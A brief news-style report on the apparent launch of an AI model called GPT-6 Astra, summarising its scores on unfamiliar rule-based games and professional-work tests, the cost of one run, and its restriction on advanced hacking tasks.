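In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, software without a body of its own. It scored 98.6% on unfamiliar computer games with fixed rules when the software kept its reasoning between moves, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer moves than the median member of the public who finished. That run cost about $17,000, more than paying people to play the same games would have cost. OpenAI reports that it scored 59% and 41% on two tests of professional computer work, with no human score for comparison. OpenAI offers it to paying customers but blocks advanced hacking tasks. The launch is not evidence of how much work customers will hand over to it.
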